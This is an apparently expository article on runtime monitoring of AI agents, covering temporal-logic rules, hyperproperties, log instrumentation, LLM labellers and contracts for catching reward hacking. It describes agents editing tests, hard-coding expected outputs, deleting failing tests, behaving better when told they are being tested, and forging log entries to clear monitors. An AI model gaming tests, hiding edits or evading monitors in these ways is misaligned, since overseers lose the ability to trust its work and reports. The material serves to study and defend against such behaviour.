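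*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows that every rule has a closest safety approximation, the strictest safety property that every trace satisfying the rule also satisfies. This approximation has exactly the same bad prefixes as the rule, so a monitor for it reports every violation that any monitor could report. A matching co-safety approximation has exactly the same good prefixes as the rule. A monitor that runs both can also report when it can no longer reach a verdict of violation, a verdict of satisfaction, or any verdict at all.

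The approximation shows how much of a rule a monitor checks. For the test-file rule joined to the repair rule, the closest safety property is just the test-file rule. A developer who sees no violations therefore knows that the agent left the tests alone, but not whether it will repair what it broke. This makes the approximation a better guide than the label "monitorable", which applies to this joined rule but not to the rover's more informative rule.

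### Agents whose runs end

When an agent works on one task and then submits its answer, LTLf makes every rule either true or false once the run is over. Aceto and colleagues accept that if traces are finite and the monitor can observe the end, every property is monitorable, so the question of which properties are monitorable becomes less relevant. They are right for someone who grades finished runs. If the boat race stops after ten minutes and the boat hasn't finished, "the boat eventually finishes" is false.

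LTLf makes some rules decidable from a finite run by changing what they require. In LTLf, `G F pass` and `F G pass` both mean that the last event is a passing test run. That is a poor substitute for "the fix keeps working", which concerns the months after the agent's run ends.

The log must also show whether the run has ended. A log may stop because the agent has finished, has crashed or is waiting for a slow test suite. The repair rule has a final verdict only in the first two cases.

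Other agents, such as one that watches a code repository and repairs failures as they appear, have no natural end. For these, a variant of LTL called RV-LTL splits "undecided" into two provisional verdicts, much as Xiao and colleagues do. On the repair rule, its verdict changes to "presumably false" at each failure and back to "presumably true" at each repair. Amjad and colleagues note that these provisional verdicts are not guaranteed to be sound. A supervisor can learn from them that a failure is outstanding, but not whether the agent will repair it.

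Even when a run ends, the verdict may come too late. The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's build-cache file also failed to file a report. Under the rule `G (delete → F report)`, the violation becomes certain only when the agent finishes, and by then the file is gone. Requiring the report first solves this. `G (delete → (true S report))` allows a deletion only if the agent has already filed a report, so it is a safety property, and the monitor can reach a verdict at the moment of deletion. The claim rule also checks the past, at the moment the agent makes a claim. Some duties can't be moved earlier like this. A repair, for example, has to come after the failure.

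### Adding a deadline

A deadline makes such a duty checkable during the run. F≤k φ means "φ is true now or at one of the next k events", and is short for φ ∨ X φ ∨ X X φ and so on, up to k steps ahead. The repair rule becomes `G (fail → F≤k pass)`.

The rule that every failing test run must be followed by a passing one within k events is a safety property. If a trace violates it, a test run fails at some position i and no run passes after that, up to and including position i + k. No continuation can undo the violation, so the trace up to i + k is a bad prefix. The monitor has to track only the oldest failure that the agent has not yet repaired. It needs k + 2 states: one for no outstanding failure, one for each number of events left before the deadline (k down to 1), and one for "violated".

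With the same change, a monitor would have caught the boat's failure to finish. "The boat finishes within k events" is both a safety and a co-safety property, so a monitor can reach a verdict on every run that lasts long enough.

The new rule differs from the one the developer meant. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that rewriting a rule to make it monitorable can reduce its generality, though they consider it the best solution for simple cases like the tank inspection. Adding a deadline to the repair rule cannot add misses, because any trace that meets the deadline also satisfies the original rule. But it can add false alarms about honest agents, because whatever k the developer chooses, some honest repair will take k + 1 events.

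A deadline doesn't make the rule much harder to game, either. With k = 20, an agent could break the tests, restore them 20 events later and immediately break them again. It could repeat this forever without a violation, although the tests would be broken almost all the time. A deadline may even encourage other shortcuts, because deleting a failing test is often the quickest way to get a passing run. The developer therefore still needs the test-file rule.

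The deadline's unit also matters. An agent that stops acting produces no events, so a deadline counted in events never expires. A deadline in minutes avoids this if the monitor also receives clock ticks as events, but then a slow test suite can make an honest agent miss the deadline.

Time limits have the opposite effect on rules about what must always hold. A finite run can't confirm "the fix never fails", but it can confirm "the fix does not fail for 30 days". The second rule is weaker, so the change adds misses instead of false alarms. Bollig describes a system in which every hidden error eventually produces a visible signal, but the delay can be arbitrarily long, so no trial period is long enough to reveal every error. The leap-year bug is a milder case. If the program only checks the current date, a fix that hard-codes 29 February 2028 would pass any trial that ended before 29 February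 2032.

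## Which gaming shows only when several runs are compared?

An agent sometimes opens a page that contains the answer key and then answers the question correctly. It may have worked the answer out or copied it, and the trace can look the same either way. The tester can help distinguish the two by putting a wrong answer in the key and running the agent again. An agent that copies will then get the question wrong, while one that works the answer out will give the same answer as before.

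### Rules about pairs of runs

An LTL rule applies to one trace at a time. A hyperproperty is a property of a set of traces, usually all the traces a system can produce. HyperLTL extends LTL to express hyperproperties. Its formulas begin with quantifiers over traces, "for every trace π" (∀π) or "there is a trace π" (∃π), and a subscript on each predicate shows which trace it refers to.

Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, start with a confidentiality rule. Any two runs must agree on when `a` happens, or an observer might learn something secret from the difference:

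`∀π. ∀π′. G (a_π ↔ a_π′)`

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` in the first trace | true | false | false | true | false |
| `a` in the second trace | true | true | false | false | true |

The traces differ at the second, fourth and fifth events, so together they violate the rule. A system that produced only the first trace, or only the second, would comply.

The classic hyperproperty in computer security is non-interference. As *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) defines it, any two traces with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. Changing a secret input must therefore make no difference that an outsider can see. For an AI agent, the "secret" input can be anything that ought not to affect its behaviour, even if the agent can read it:

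| What differs between the runs | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| the answer in a leaked key | the agent's answer |
| a line saying that the task is a test | the agent's actions |
| the customer's mood | whether the agent offers the rating link |

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) connects test awareness to non-interference. It lists test awareness and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) among the properties that can be detected only by comparing two executions. Its experiments cover data leaks and sycophancy, so the connection to test awareness remains an analogy. The answer-key row extends the same idea to dependence on an answer key. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) tests that kind of dependence but describes it as a question of where a success came from, without mentioning non-interference.

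Strict non-interference would forbid too much in coding tasks, because an agent can legitimately learn from tests what the user wants. The tester therefore has to change a detail that should not affect the solution. In the leap-year task, the test could use 29 February 2024 in one run and 29 February 2028 in another. A genuine repair accepts both dates in both runs. An agent that hard-codes the expected output, as in trace B, produces two functions that each accept only the date in their own test. The tester can see that the functions disagree without knowing which dates are valid.

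Security researchers use the term declassification for information that a policy deliberately lets through. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses declassification to define an agent's permitted purpose, and argues that guardrails watching a single run cannot enforce a purpose defined by comparing runs.

### How much one trace can reveal

One trace can still provide statistical evidence. Suppose an assistant serves many customers and sometimes gives one customer another's data. If it states a plausible delivery address, nobody can tell from the conversation whose address it is. But if it gives the delivery address as "O+", which is a blood type, a reader can tell from that conversation alone that something has gone wrong.

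Xu puts a limit on what any monitor can do with one trace. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a leak. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₀, P₁), is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean traces it approves. For every monitor that sees one trace,

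balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

At a distance of 0, even the best possible monitor does no better than chance. Xu built a set of cases with this distance by drawing two interchangeable values and deciding at random which belonged to the customer. Language models that read one trace averaged 50.5%. They averaged 50.4% when told to imagine a second run and compare it with the first, because the imagined value usually repeated the one they had already seen. With a real second run they averaged 65.8%, and adding an explicit comparison rule raised this to 90.0%.

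The models also missed leaks that a single trace did reveal. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, a 20-line program caught every case, but nine models averaged 60.9%. Asking whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. These were older models, up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may well do better on these leaks, but they can't do better on leaks that a single trace doesn't reveal.

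### When more runs never settle the question

A rule that must hold for every pair of runs, π and π′, is fairly easy to monitor, because one pair that breaks it is enough to show a violation. No number of good pairs can confirm the rule, since a later run might break it when paired with an earlier one. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits cascades of language models, treats a divergence in its paired tests as evidence of a violation, but treats a pass as showing only that the sampled runs contained none.

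Such a rule is too strict for an agent that makes random choices, because two runs may differ even when their inputs are identical. *MGHyper* (2019) notes that rules about non-deterministic systems often need "for every" followed by "there is". For the answer key, a rule of this kind would require that, for every run, there is a run without the key that gives the same answer. The agent could then have given that answer anyway. If `key` is true throughout any run in which the key is available, and `a` records a yes-or-no answer, the formula is:

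`∀π. ∃π′. G (¬key_π′ ∧ (a_π ↔ a_π′))`

No monitor can ever reach a verdict on this rule from observed runs alone. That follows from a theorem by Stucki and colleagues about formulas of the form `∀π. ∃π′. G P`, where P compares the current events of two traces. A black-box monitor knows only the formula and the runs it has seen, so it must treat every further trace as possible. The theorem states that such a formula is non-monitorable for a black-box monitor exactly when P meets two conditions:

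- P is non-reflexive: for some event v, P(v, v) is false, so v does not match itself.
- P is serial: for every event v, there is some event v′ that makes P(v, v′) true, so every event has a possible match.

The answer-key rule meets both conditions. An event with the key available does not match itself, because its match must lack the key. Every event has a possible match, which is an event with the same answer and no key.

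The proof shows that no finite collection of runs can settle whether the system satisfies the rule. If the system can produce every possible trace, seriality guarantees each trace a partner and the rule is satisfied. If every run instead continues with the same event v, which does not match itself, no trace has a partner at that position and the rule is violated. A monitor that has observed a thousand runs without the key, none of which gave the suspicious answer, can't rule out that the next such run will.

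If either condition fails, the rule is monitorable but does not really compare runs. When P is reflexive, every run can serve as its own match, so the rule always holds. When P is not serial, some event has no possible match, and a single run containing that event proves a violation.

The theorem does not apply if a tester fixes the set of runs in advance. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes monitors that read a fixed number of runs in parallel from those that receive an unlimited series one at a time. If the set has 100 runs, "there is a run" means "there is a run among these 100", which a program can check. But the verdict then covers only those runs, and an honest agent may fail just because it happened not to repeat an answer.

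### Using knowledge of the system

Grey-box monitoring uses partial knowledge of what the system can do to rule out some of the continuations that a black-box monitor must allow. Stucki and colleagues apply it to data minimality, a privacy rule that a program should collect only the data it uses. Under this rule, any two values of an input must produce different outputs for at least one setting of the other inputs.

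A program g(x, y) always returns x, but its specification requires y to affect the output for at least one x. A monitor observes g(1, 1) = 1 and g(1, 2) = 1. A black-box monitor can't report a violation from these runs, because y might matter for some other x. A grey-box monitor can use a program analyser to check whether any such x exists. If the analyser proves that none does, the violation is certain. If the analysis is inconclusive, the verdict stays undecided.

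Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, use generators to supply the missing runs. Generators are functions that construct traces from what is known about the system. A generator can be useful even if it produces some traces that the system could not. If its traces include every run the system could produce, and none of them matches the observed run, then no real run matches it either.

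Static analysis works well for the code that an agent writes. A date function, for example, is an ordinary program, so an analyser may be able to show that it accepts only one leap day. Static analysis is much less useful for the agent itself, which no analyser can examine in this way.

Even a perfect model might not help much. A language model that samples its output at random may have a tiny probability of giving almost any short answer, and the answer-key rule counts one such run as a match. An agent that gives the right answer once in a million runs without the key, and every time with it, would comply with the rule. For random agents, it is therefore more useful to compare how often something happens under each condition.

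### Planting right and wrong answers

Luo and Peng's benchmark, AcquaBench (July 2026), makes this comparison for planted answers. It uses 135 questions that require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each question has three versions. In the first, the agent has only the intended information. The second adds a sentence stating the correct answer to one of the sources. The third adds the same sentence with a wrong answer of similar type and length. The agents encountered the planted sentence through four channels (document retrieval, tool output, memory and messages from another agent), which gave 540 matched sets per model.

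| Model | Nothing planted | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The wrong-answer version makes the test convincing because the two documents differ only in the planted value. Without it, a change in the agent's score might come from adding any document, whatever it contained. Llama-3.1-8B answered 383 questions correctly with the right value and 243 with the wrong one, so its answer must have changed in at least 140 of the 540 pairs. In one of them, the agent had to name the screenwriter of Alain Resnais's second film. It failed with nothing planted, correctly named Alain Robbe-Grillet when a planted source did, and gave the wrong name when the source was wrong.

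Luo and Peng also tried a detector that reads one trace and looks for a single source covering both the question and the agent's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked a success that relied on the planted answer above an honestly earned one 93% of the time. When they split the answer across two sources, neither of which was enough alone, that rate fell to 38%, which is worse than chance. The model still scored 11.8 points higher with the correct value than with the wrong one.

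These are small models from 2024, and an experiment with planted answers doesn't measure how often agents find leaked answers in practice. The agents may not have done anything wrong, since looking up information was part of the task. The experiment measures whether success depends on the planted value. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the benchmark's designers intended.

### Telling the agent that it is being tested

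*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a smaller experiment from November 2026 that used a honeypot, an environment that tempts an agent to take an illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt included an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

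A monitor could catch the shortcut in any one of these runs, but only comparing them shows that the agent behaves better when it is told about the test. If a developer measures how often an agent cheats in tests, an agent that cheats less only when it recognises a test is also gaming that measure.

The result comes from one environment and one wording, which peralice picked because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative. The line may also have hinted at what the user cared about. If so, the agent was responding to an implied instruction, and the drop is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

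Developers could run this comparison more thoroughly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation invariance as a model behaving the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in Claude's constitution. The company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

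### What a live monitor lacks

A monitor attached to a working agent observes each task once, with whatever inputs the user provided. It can't change the answer key and rerun the task, and if the agent has sent an email or deleted a file, a second run would not start from the same state. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties with Circuits*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2022) note that existing methods for monitoring hyperproperties often assume that an execution can be restarted or that all of a system's executions can be observed. Their design avoids such assumptions, but only for a restricted class of rules that excludes non-interference.

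Comparing runs from different users is a partial substitute for a controlled test. Logs might show that a customer-service agent sends its rating link to fewer angry customers than happy ones, but angry customers may also have harder problems or leave sooner. In a controlled test, the tester can keep the problem the same and change only the customer's mood.

The tester must then decide how large a difference counts as a violation. Xu proves that if two conditions can produce the same set of responses with different probabilities, no finite number of runs can establish a difference with zero risk of error. Detecting a difference of size ε at a fixed error rate takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², so detecting Fable 5.1's 4-point drop takes about 45 times as many runs as detecting Fable 5.2's 27-point drop. *CascadeLedger* reduces this problem by giving both runs the same random draws,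 which requires control over the system's randomness. Even a clear difference does not show which successful runs relied on the answer key.

The results also depend on which part of the output the tester compares. A tester that flagged any difference in wording would flag nearly every honest pair, since language models rarely phrase something the same way twice. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested piece of data, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. An agent that recognises the rerun as a test may also behave well until the comparison ends.

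## What must the monitor be able to see?

A monitor can't check the test-file rule unless it receives a record of file changes. Developers therefore have to decide which parts of an agent system to instrument, because even a well-written rule can't detect a violation if the events it depends on are missing from the log.

### Where the events come from

Software can record events at several boundaries in an agent system: where the model receives a prompt and returns a reply, where the program around it calls tools, where the tools change files, and where some agents pass tasks to others. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitoring system with adapters for three common pieces of agent software: LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows; the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools; and Agent2Agent, which lets one agent delegate work to another.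 At some boundaries the adapter can hold an operation until the monitor has checked it, but at others it only reports what has already happened.

The table follows Ferrando's adapters, with a row added for file changes.

| Boundary | What an event can contain | Visible before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | the prompt and the reply | no |
| Tool call | the tool's name and arguments, then its result | yes, if the call goes through the adapter |
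| File change | the path and the old and new contents | only through a monitored file tool or the operating system |
| Delegated task | the request, then status updates and results | the request, but not the other agent's work |

A monitor needs to see an operation before it runs mainly in order to block it. For detection, a later report is enough if it is complete, but an adapter misses any operation that bypasses it. File changes are commonly missed. For example, if a coding agent runs `python fix.py`, the tool call includes the script's name but not the files that the script will change.

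Comparing the files themselves is more reliable. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, took a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of each test file at the start and end of a run, and flagged the run if any file's hash had changed. This catches edits however they are made, but misses an agent that edits a test, gets a passing result and then restores the original. Hashing after every command would catch that too, unless the agent did all three steps in a single command.

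Hashes also can't show whether an agent has read a file. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a 2026 benchmark, detects reads with a mock file system. It plants the correct answer in a hidden file and flags any agent that opens it. Whether a read matters depends on the task. Gomez does not count reading the tests as gaming.

An attempt and its effect are separate events. If the agent tries to edit a test and the operating system refuses, the log should show an attempt with no completed edit, and the rule must specify which of the two it forbids. In Ferrando's experiments, an approval counts only once it is complete, while a risky action counts as soon as the agent requests it.

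The agent's final answer is a poor substitute for any of these records. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems whose checkers were defective. In the main experiment, agents edited a test file in 95 runs but disclosed the edit in their final answer in only three of them. Across all 1,800 runs, a classifier found concerns about the tests in the reasoning or code comments of 797 runs, but in the final answers of only 213. Ferrando (2025) points out in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that a monitor has no access to the model's full internal state, so even the reasoning text is incomplete evidence.

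### When two traces look the same

Ferrando's 2026 paper gives an exact condition for when a monitor sees enough. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a trace τ, after the software has dropped some events and fields. Let b(τ) be the right answer to the question at hand, such as whether the agent has edited a test, and let H be the set of traces that can occur. A monitor that always gives the right answer exists exactly when, for every τ and τ′ in H,

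obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

In words, no two traces that look the same to the monitor may deserve different answers.

To prove this, suppose first that some monitor is always right. It gives the same answer for any two traces in H that look the same to it, so those traces must have the same right answer. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each possible observation, we can choose any trace in H that produces it and record the right answer for that trace. Every other trace in H that produces the observation has the same right answer, so the resulting list is a correct monitor. This proves only that the list exists, and it may be infinite or impractical to compute.

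To show that a log is inadequate, it is therefore enough to find one pair of traces. The leap-year task supplies a pair for each of these logs:

| What the log records | Honest trace | Gaming trace that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| only "tests passed" | repairs the function | edits the test |
| also which files changed | repairs the function | hard-codes the expected output |
| also the contents of each change | writes the repair itself | copies the same repair from the project's updated code online |

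The third pair assumes that the task forbids looking up the fix. A network log would separate those two traces. Some gaming remains even when the log is complete, but that is a problem with the rules rather than the instrumentation.

Whether a log is sufficient also depends on the question. Gomez's hashes can show whether the test file is different at the end of a run, but not whether the agent gamed the task. In 70 of the 95 runs with an edited test file, the agent also submitted a correct solution. In ten, the solution was wrong and the altered checker passed it. In the remaining 15, either the checker still caught a wrong solution or the audit could not settle the case. The hash changed in all 95 runs, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Gomez counted every edit as reward hacking, which makes the label easy to check but includes runs that many developers would accept.

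Gomez's other detector, a language model that read the final code but not the tool calls, had the reverse gap. It could catch hard-coded answers, which made up 50 of the 85 hacks in the baseline condition, but it could not see the edits in the 35 runs in which the agent changed the tests.

Even one missing field can cause a monitor to miss a violation. Ferrando tested the rule that an agent may send an incident report only after someone has approved a report on that incident. With all the relevant events, the monitor stopped all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. Without the field that identified the incident, it let one unsafe report through, because it couldn't tell that the approval was for incident A and the report was on incident B. When it received only the reporting events and not the approvals, it blocked both safe requests. A cautious monitor can avoid misses by rejecting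 everything ambiguous, but when information is missing, it also blocks legitimate work.

Dropping events that seem irrelevant can also change what a rule means. If an approval expires after six events, filtering out routine diagnostic steps makes an old approval look recent.

### Inferring a hidden fault from later events

Sometimes a monitor can't see a fault when it happens but can infer later that it occurred. Bollig illustrates this with four systems. Each normally emits the same ordinary signal forever, and an observer can't see errors directly.

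| What follows or accompanies an error | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|
| one more ordinary signal, then a warning signal forever | the error, two steps after it happened |
| ordinary signals forever | nothing |
| a blank step at the moment of the error, then ordinary signals | the error, immediately |
| any number of ordinary signals, then a warning signal forever | the error eventually, with no fixed limit on the delay |

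A system is diagnosable within D steps if the observer always knows about an error D steps after it occurs. Bollig proves that a system fails to be diagnosable within D steps exactly when two traces look the same up to step k + D, but one has an error at step k and the other has no error up to step k + D. This is close to Ferrando's condition, except that the observer gets D more steps of evidence. Given a finite-state model of the system, software can search for such a pair in polynomial time. Nobody has such a model of a language-model agent, but a developer can still look for pairs by hand.

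Suppose an agent edits a test and the evaluator keeps only the final score. This resembles Bollig's second system, where nothing later reveals the error. If the evaluator then runs an untouched copy of the tests, a function that is still broken will fail them, and that failure provides the missing warning signal.

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, do the same for hard-coding. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, holds out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. It flags a program as potential reward hacking if it passes all the visible tests but fails a held-out one. Bollig's warning appears only after an error, but a program written in good faith can also fail a held-out test because of a bug, so this signal is weaker. Agents often combine a general algorithm with hard-coded cases, and such programs can pass many of the held-out tests.

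The blank step in Bollig's third system is useful only if the log preserves it. Numbered log entries would show that something is missing. If the logging software drops the blank step without leaving a gap, the observer is in the same position as in the second system.

### Gaps and forgeries in the log

Events can also go wrong on their way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, model four kinds of fault in a log and ask which rules are immune to each. The two rules for the coding agent differ considerably:

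| Fault in the log | Test-file rule | Claim rule |
|---|---|---|
| An event is missing | can cause a miss | a lost edit can cause a miss; a lost passing run can cause a false alarm |
| Two neighbouring events swap places | same final verdict | can cause either error |
| An event appears twice in a row | no effect | no effect |
| One event turns into another | can cause either error | can cause either error |

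A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict even when information is missing. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, keep an unknown value as a variable in the formula and solve the formula again as more observations arrive. If the log doesn't show whether a command changed a file, but the tests passed after that command, the claim rule allows a claim either way. Their method also accepts assumptions about the system. For example, if the test folder is read-only, a command with unclear effects cannot have edited a test. In Ferrando's terms, the assumption removes traces from H, which also removes some of the troublesome pairs.

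Existing logs often lack whole categories of information. Kekatos and colleagues examined 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use planted instructions to hijack an agent. None of the runs contained an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. A rule that requires approval before every irreversible action therefore flags every irreversible action, as a list of forbidden tools would. None of the three attack benchmarks in the study had real timestamps either, so a rule that requires approval within the past 24 hours could not be tested on them. The paper proposes twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, and the state before and after the action.

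An attacker may also forge what the log contains. One of the study's rules flags a bank transfer unless the payee appeared earlier in the account data. Kekatos and colleagues added one line, formatted like an account record, to the text the agent read. This cleared 94% of the 403 runs the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if a lookup made by the agent had returned the name. The same attack never worked on the revised rule. Detections and false alarms on the original logs stayed the same, so those logs alone would not have shown any difference between the two versions.

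A coding agent could exploit the same weakness by printing "all tests passed" from its own script. The predicate `pass` should therefore depend on a test-runner record that the agent can't write to.

### Turning log entries into predicates

Logs contain commands and text, but rules are written in terms of predicates such as `edit_test` and `claim`. Grounding determines from the log which predicates hold at each event.

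An ordinary program can evaluate many predicates, including the limits on call counts, token totals and argument values that Xiao and colleagues use. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking, uses a similar test for an arithmetic game in which the agent can rewrite the test file. A run counts as hacking exactly when the new file lacks the expression that checks which numbers the solution used. Such a predicate always gives the same result for the same file, and a developer can read the code to see why. It can still be wrong, because a plain text search would find the expression even if the file kept it only in a comment.

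Even sorting tools by name causes errors. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to decide whether a tool was, for example, destructive or financial, and got 47 of 54 tool names exactly right. An early version treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

Other predicates, such as "the reply admits the failure", depend on meaning, and many different sentences can satisfy them. Gomez's classifier had to separate remarks like "my solution gives the wrong answer", which is about the agent's own code, from "the expected output seems wrong", which is about the tests. Keywords are poorly suited to this, so developers use language models, which introduce errors of their own.

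### Language models as labellers and as judges

A developer who already needs a language model to read the log could also use it to produce the verdict. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) compare this with an approach in which the model only labels each event, and formula progression applies the LTL rule to the labels. They prove that the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are always correct if the labels are perfect.

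Their first experiment, published in May 2026, used logs of agents delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game and carrying out simple science tasks. The agents had rules to follow, such as delivering one package before another, or measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. Four kinds of auditor then looked for violations:

- a language model with the log and the rules in English
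- the same, with examples of compliance and violation
- the same again, with the true predicates for every step
- the LTL monitor, with a language model labelling the events.

The LTL monitor consistently had the highest F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Even with a small model as labeller, it beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the true predicates did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble following the order of events, not just recognising each one.

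The comparison favours the monitor in one respect, because the reference answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels. The monitor could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose points by reading an English rule in a reasonable way that differed from the LTL version.

A second experiment removed most of that ambiguity. Its synthetic logs listed random animals, shapes, colours and numbers, and the models had to decide whether, for example, one event occurred and another followed at a later step. The distance between the two events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On this simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about ten steps and fell to near chance, while the frontier models stayed accurate. On a rule with 16 branching sequences of events, the frontier models' accuracy also fell with distance. It also fell when they had to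 check up to 20 complex rules at once, or when each step described more objects.

The models the paper lists date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. Newer models can probably handle longer logs, and an agent with a command line could write a small monitor instead of following the events itself. That would still be the division of labour the paper recommends.

### How labelling errors accumulate

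The labellers were right 98% to 99% of the time on the science logs and 87% to 99% on the cooking logs, but only 77% to 79% on the truck logs. Larger models barely helped on the truck logs, where Qwen-7B scored 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78%.

A small error rate can still ruin a long run. Take a rule of the form "always not bad", and an honest run of n events in which nothing bad happens. Suppose that the labeller wrongly marks each event as bad with probability ε, and that its errors are independent of one another. The monitor stays silent only if all n labels are right, so

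P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Error rate per event | 10 events | 100 events | 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | more than 99.9% |
| 22% | 92% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

The last three error rates roughly match the labellers' overall accuracy, but overall accuracy counts both kinds of error, and only events wrongly labelled "bad" matter here. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 100 events, the labeller could make only about one such error in 2,000 labels.

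Unlike a false alarm, a miss does not become more likely as the run gets longer. If the agent breaks the rule once, the monitor misses it only if the labeller gets that event wrong and raises no false alarm elsewhere. But for "eventually" rules, a longer run can make a miss more likely, because one wrong label can permanently satisfy the rule.

Alamdari and colleagues restart the monitor after each verdict so that one wrong label doesn't affect the verdicts on the rest of the run. A developer can also have the model label fewer events. If a rule requires the final reply to disclose any failing test, a program can read the test results and the model has to label only the reply, so n equals one.

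Labelling errors are unlikely to be independent, because a labeller that misreads a certain command will probably misread it every time. Without independence, an error rate of ε at each of n events puts the chance of a false alarm anywhere between ε and nε, capped at 1. For a 1% error rate over 100 events, the range is 1% to 100%. Repeated errors are also easier to exploit, because an agent that finds a wording the labeller mistakes for an admission of failure can use it in every reply.

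## What do contracts add to rules about the order of events?

Trace B, in which the agent writes the expected outputs directly into the date function, passes both the test-file rule and the claim rule because they cover only which steps the agent took and in what order. A contract can also state what a piece of code must return for a given input, and a hard-coded function differs from a working one in what it returns. Contracts also divide responsibility between a component and whoever uses it, which helps distinguish an agent that cheated from one that received a broken task.

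### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Bertrand Meyer made contracts a central part of Eiffel, the programming language he designed. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), he compares calling a routine (a named piece of code, such as a function) to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is too heavy.

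Eiffel has three main kinds of contract clause:

- A precondition must be true when other code calls the routine.
- A postcondition must be true when the routine returns.
- A class invariant must be true of every object of a given type whenever other code can use it. For example, the number of entries in a table never exceeds its capacity.

A routine may break an invariant while it is working, as long as it restores it before returning.

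Eiffel can check all these conditions as the program runs, and a false one raises an error. Programmers choose how much to check, and the default is preconditions only. Meyer reasons that most bugs in a released library have probably been fixed, while new code that calls it may still be full of them. But a coding agent often writes the routine itself, so the developer has to turn on the postcondition checks that could expose its faults.

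### A sorting function that games its tests

Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts lists of numbers. The tests check that the function turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] and [5, 4] into [4, 5]. The agent hard-codes those two answers and has the function return any other list unchanged, so the function passes both tests.

A postcondition for sorting doesn't need a list of answers. Hinze, Jeuring and Löh, in *Typed Contracts for Functional Programming*, give one that applies to any input x and output y:

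- y is in order, so no element is larger than the next.
- y is a permutation of x, so every value occurs as many times in y as in x.

If a user then asks the function to sort [2, 1, 1], the function returns the list unchanged, so the first condition is false and the monitor reports a violation. The monitor would not report one for [1, 2, 3, 4], because returning a sorted list unchanged is correct. It reports a violation on the first unseen input that the function gets wrong.

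The table shows why the postcondition needs both conditions, and adds a weaker one that compares only the lengths of the lists.

| Output for [2, 1, 1] | In order? | Same length? | Permutation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 2] | yes | yes | yes |
| [2, 1, 1] | no | yes | yes |
| [] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 1, 1] | yes | yes | no |

Checking the order takes a single pass through the list. Checking for a permutation takes more computation, and Hinze and colleagues note that it almost certainly involves sorting. They suggest comparing lengths as a faster substitute, but a function could then pass by returning made-up numbers, as in the last row.

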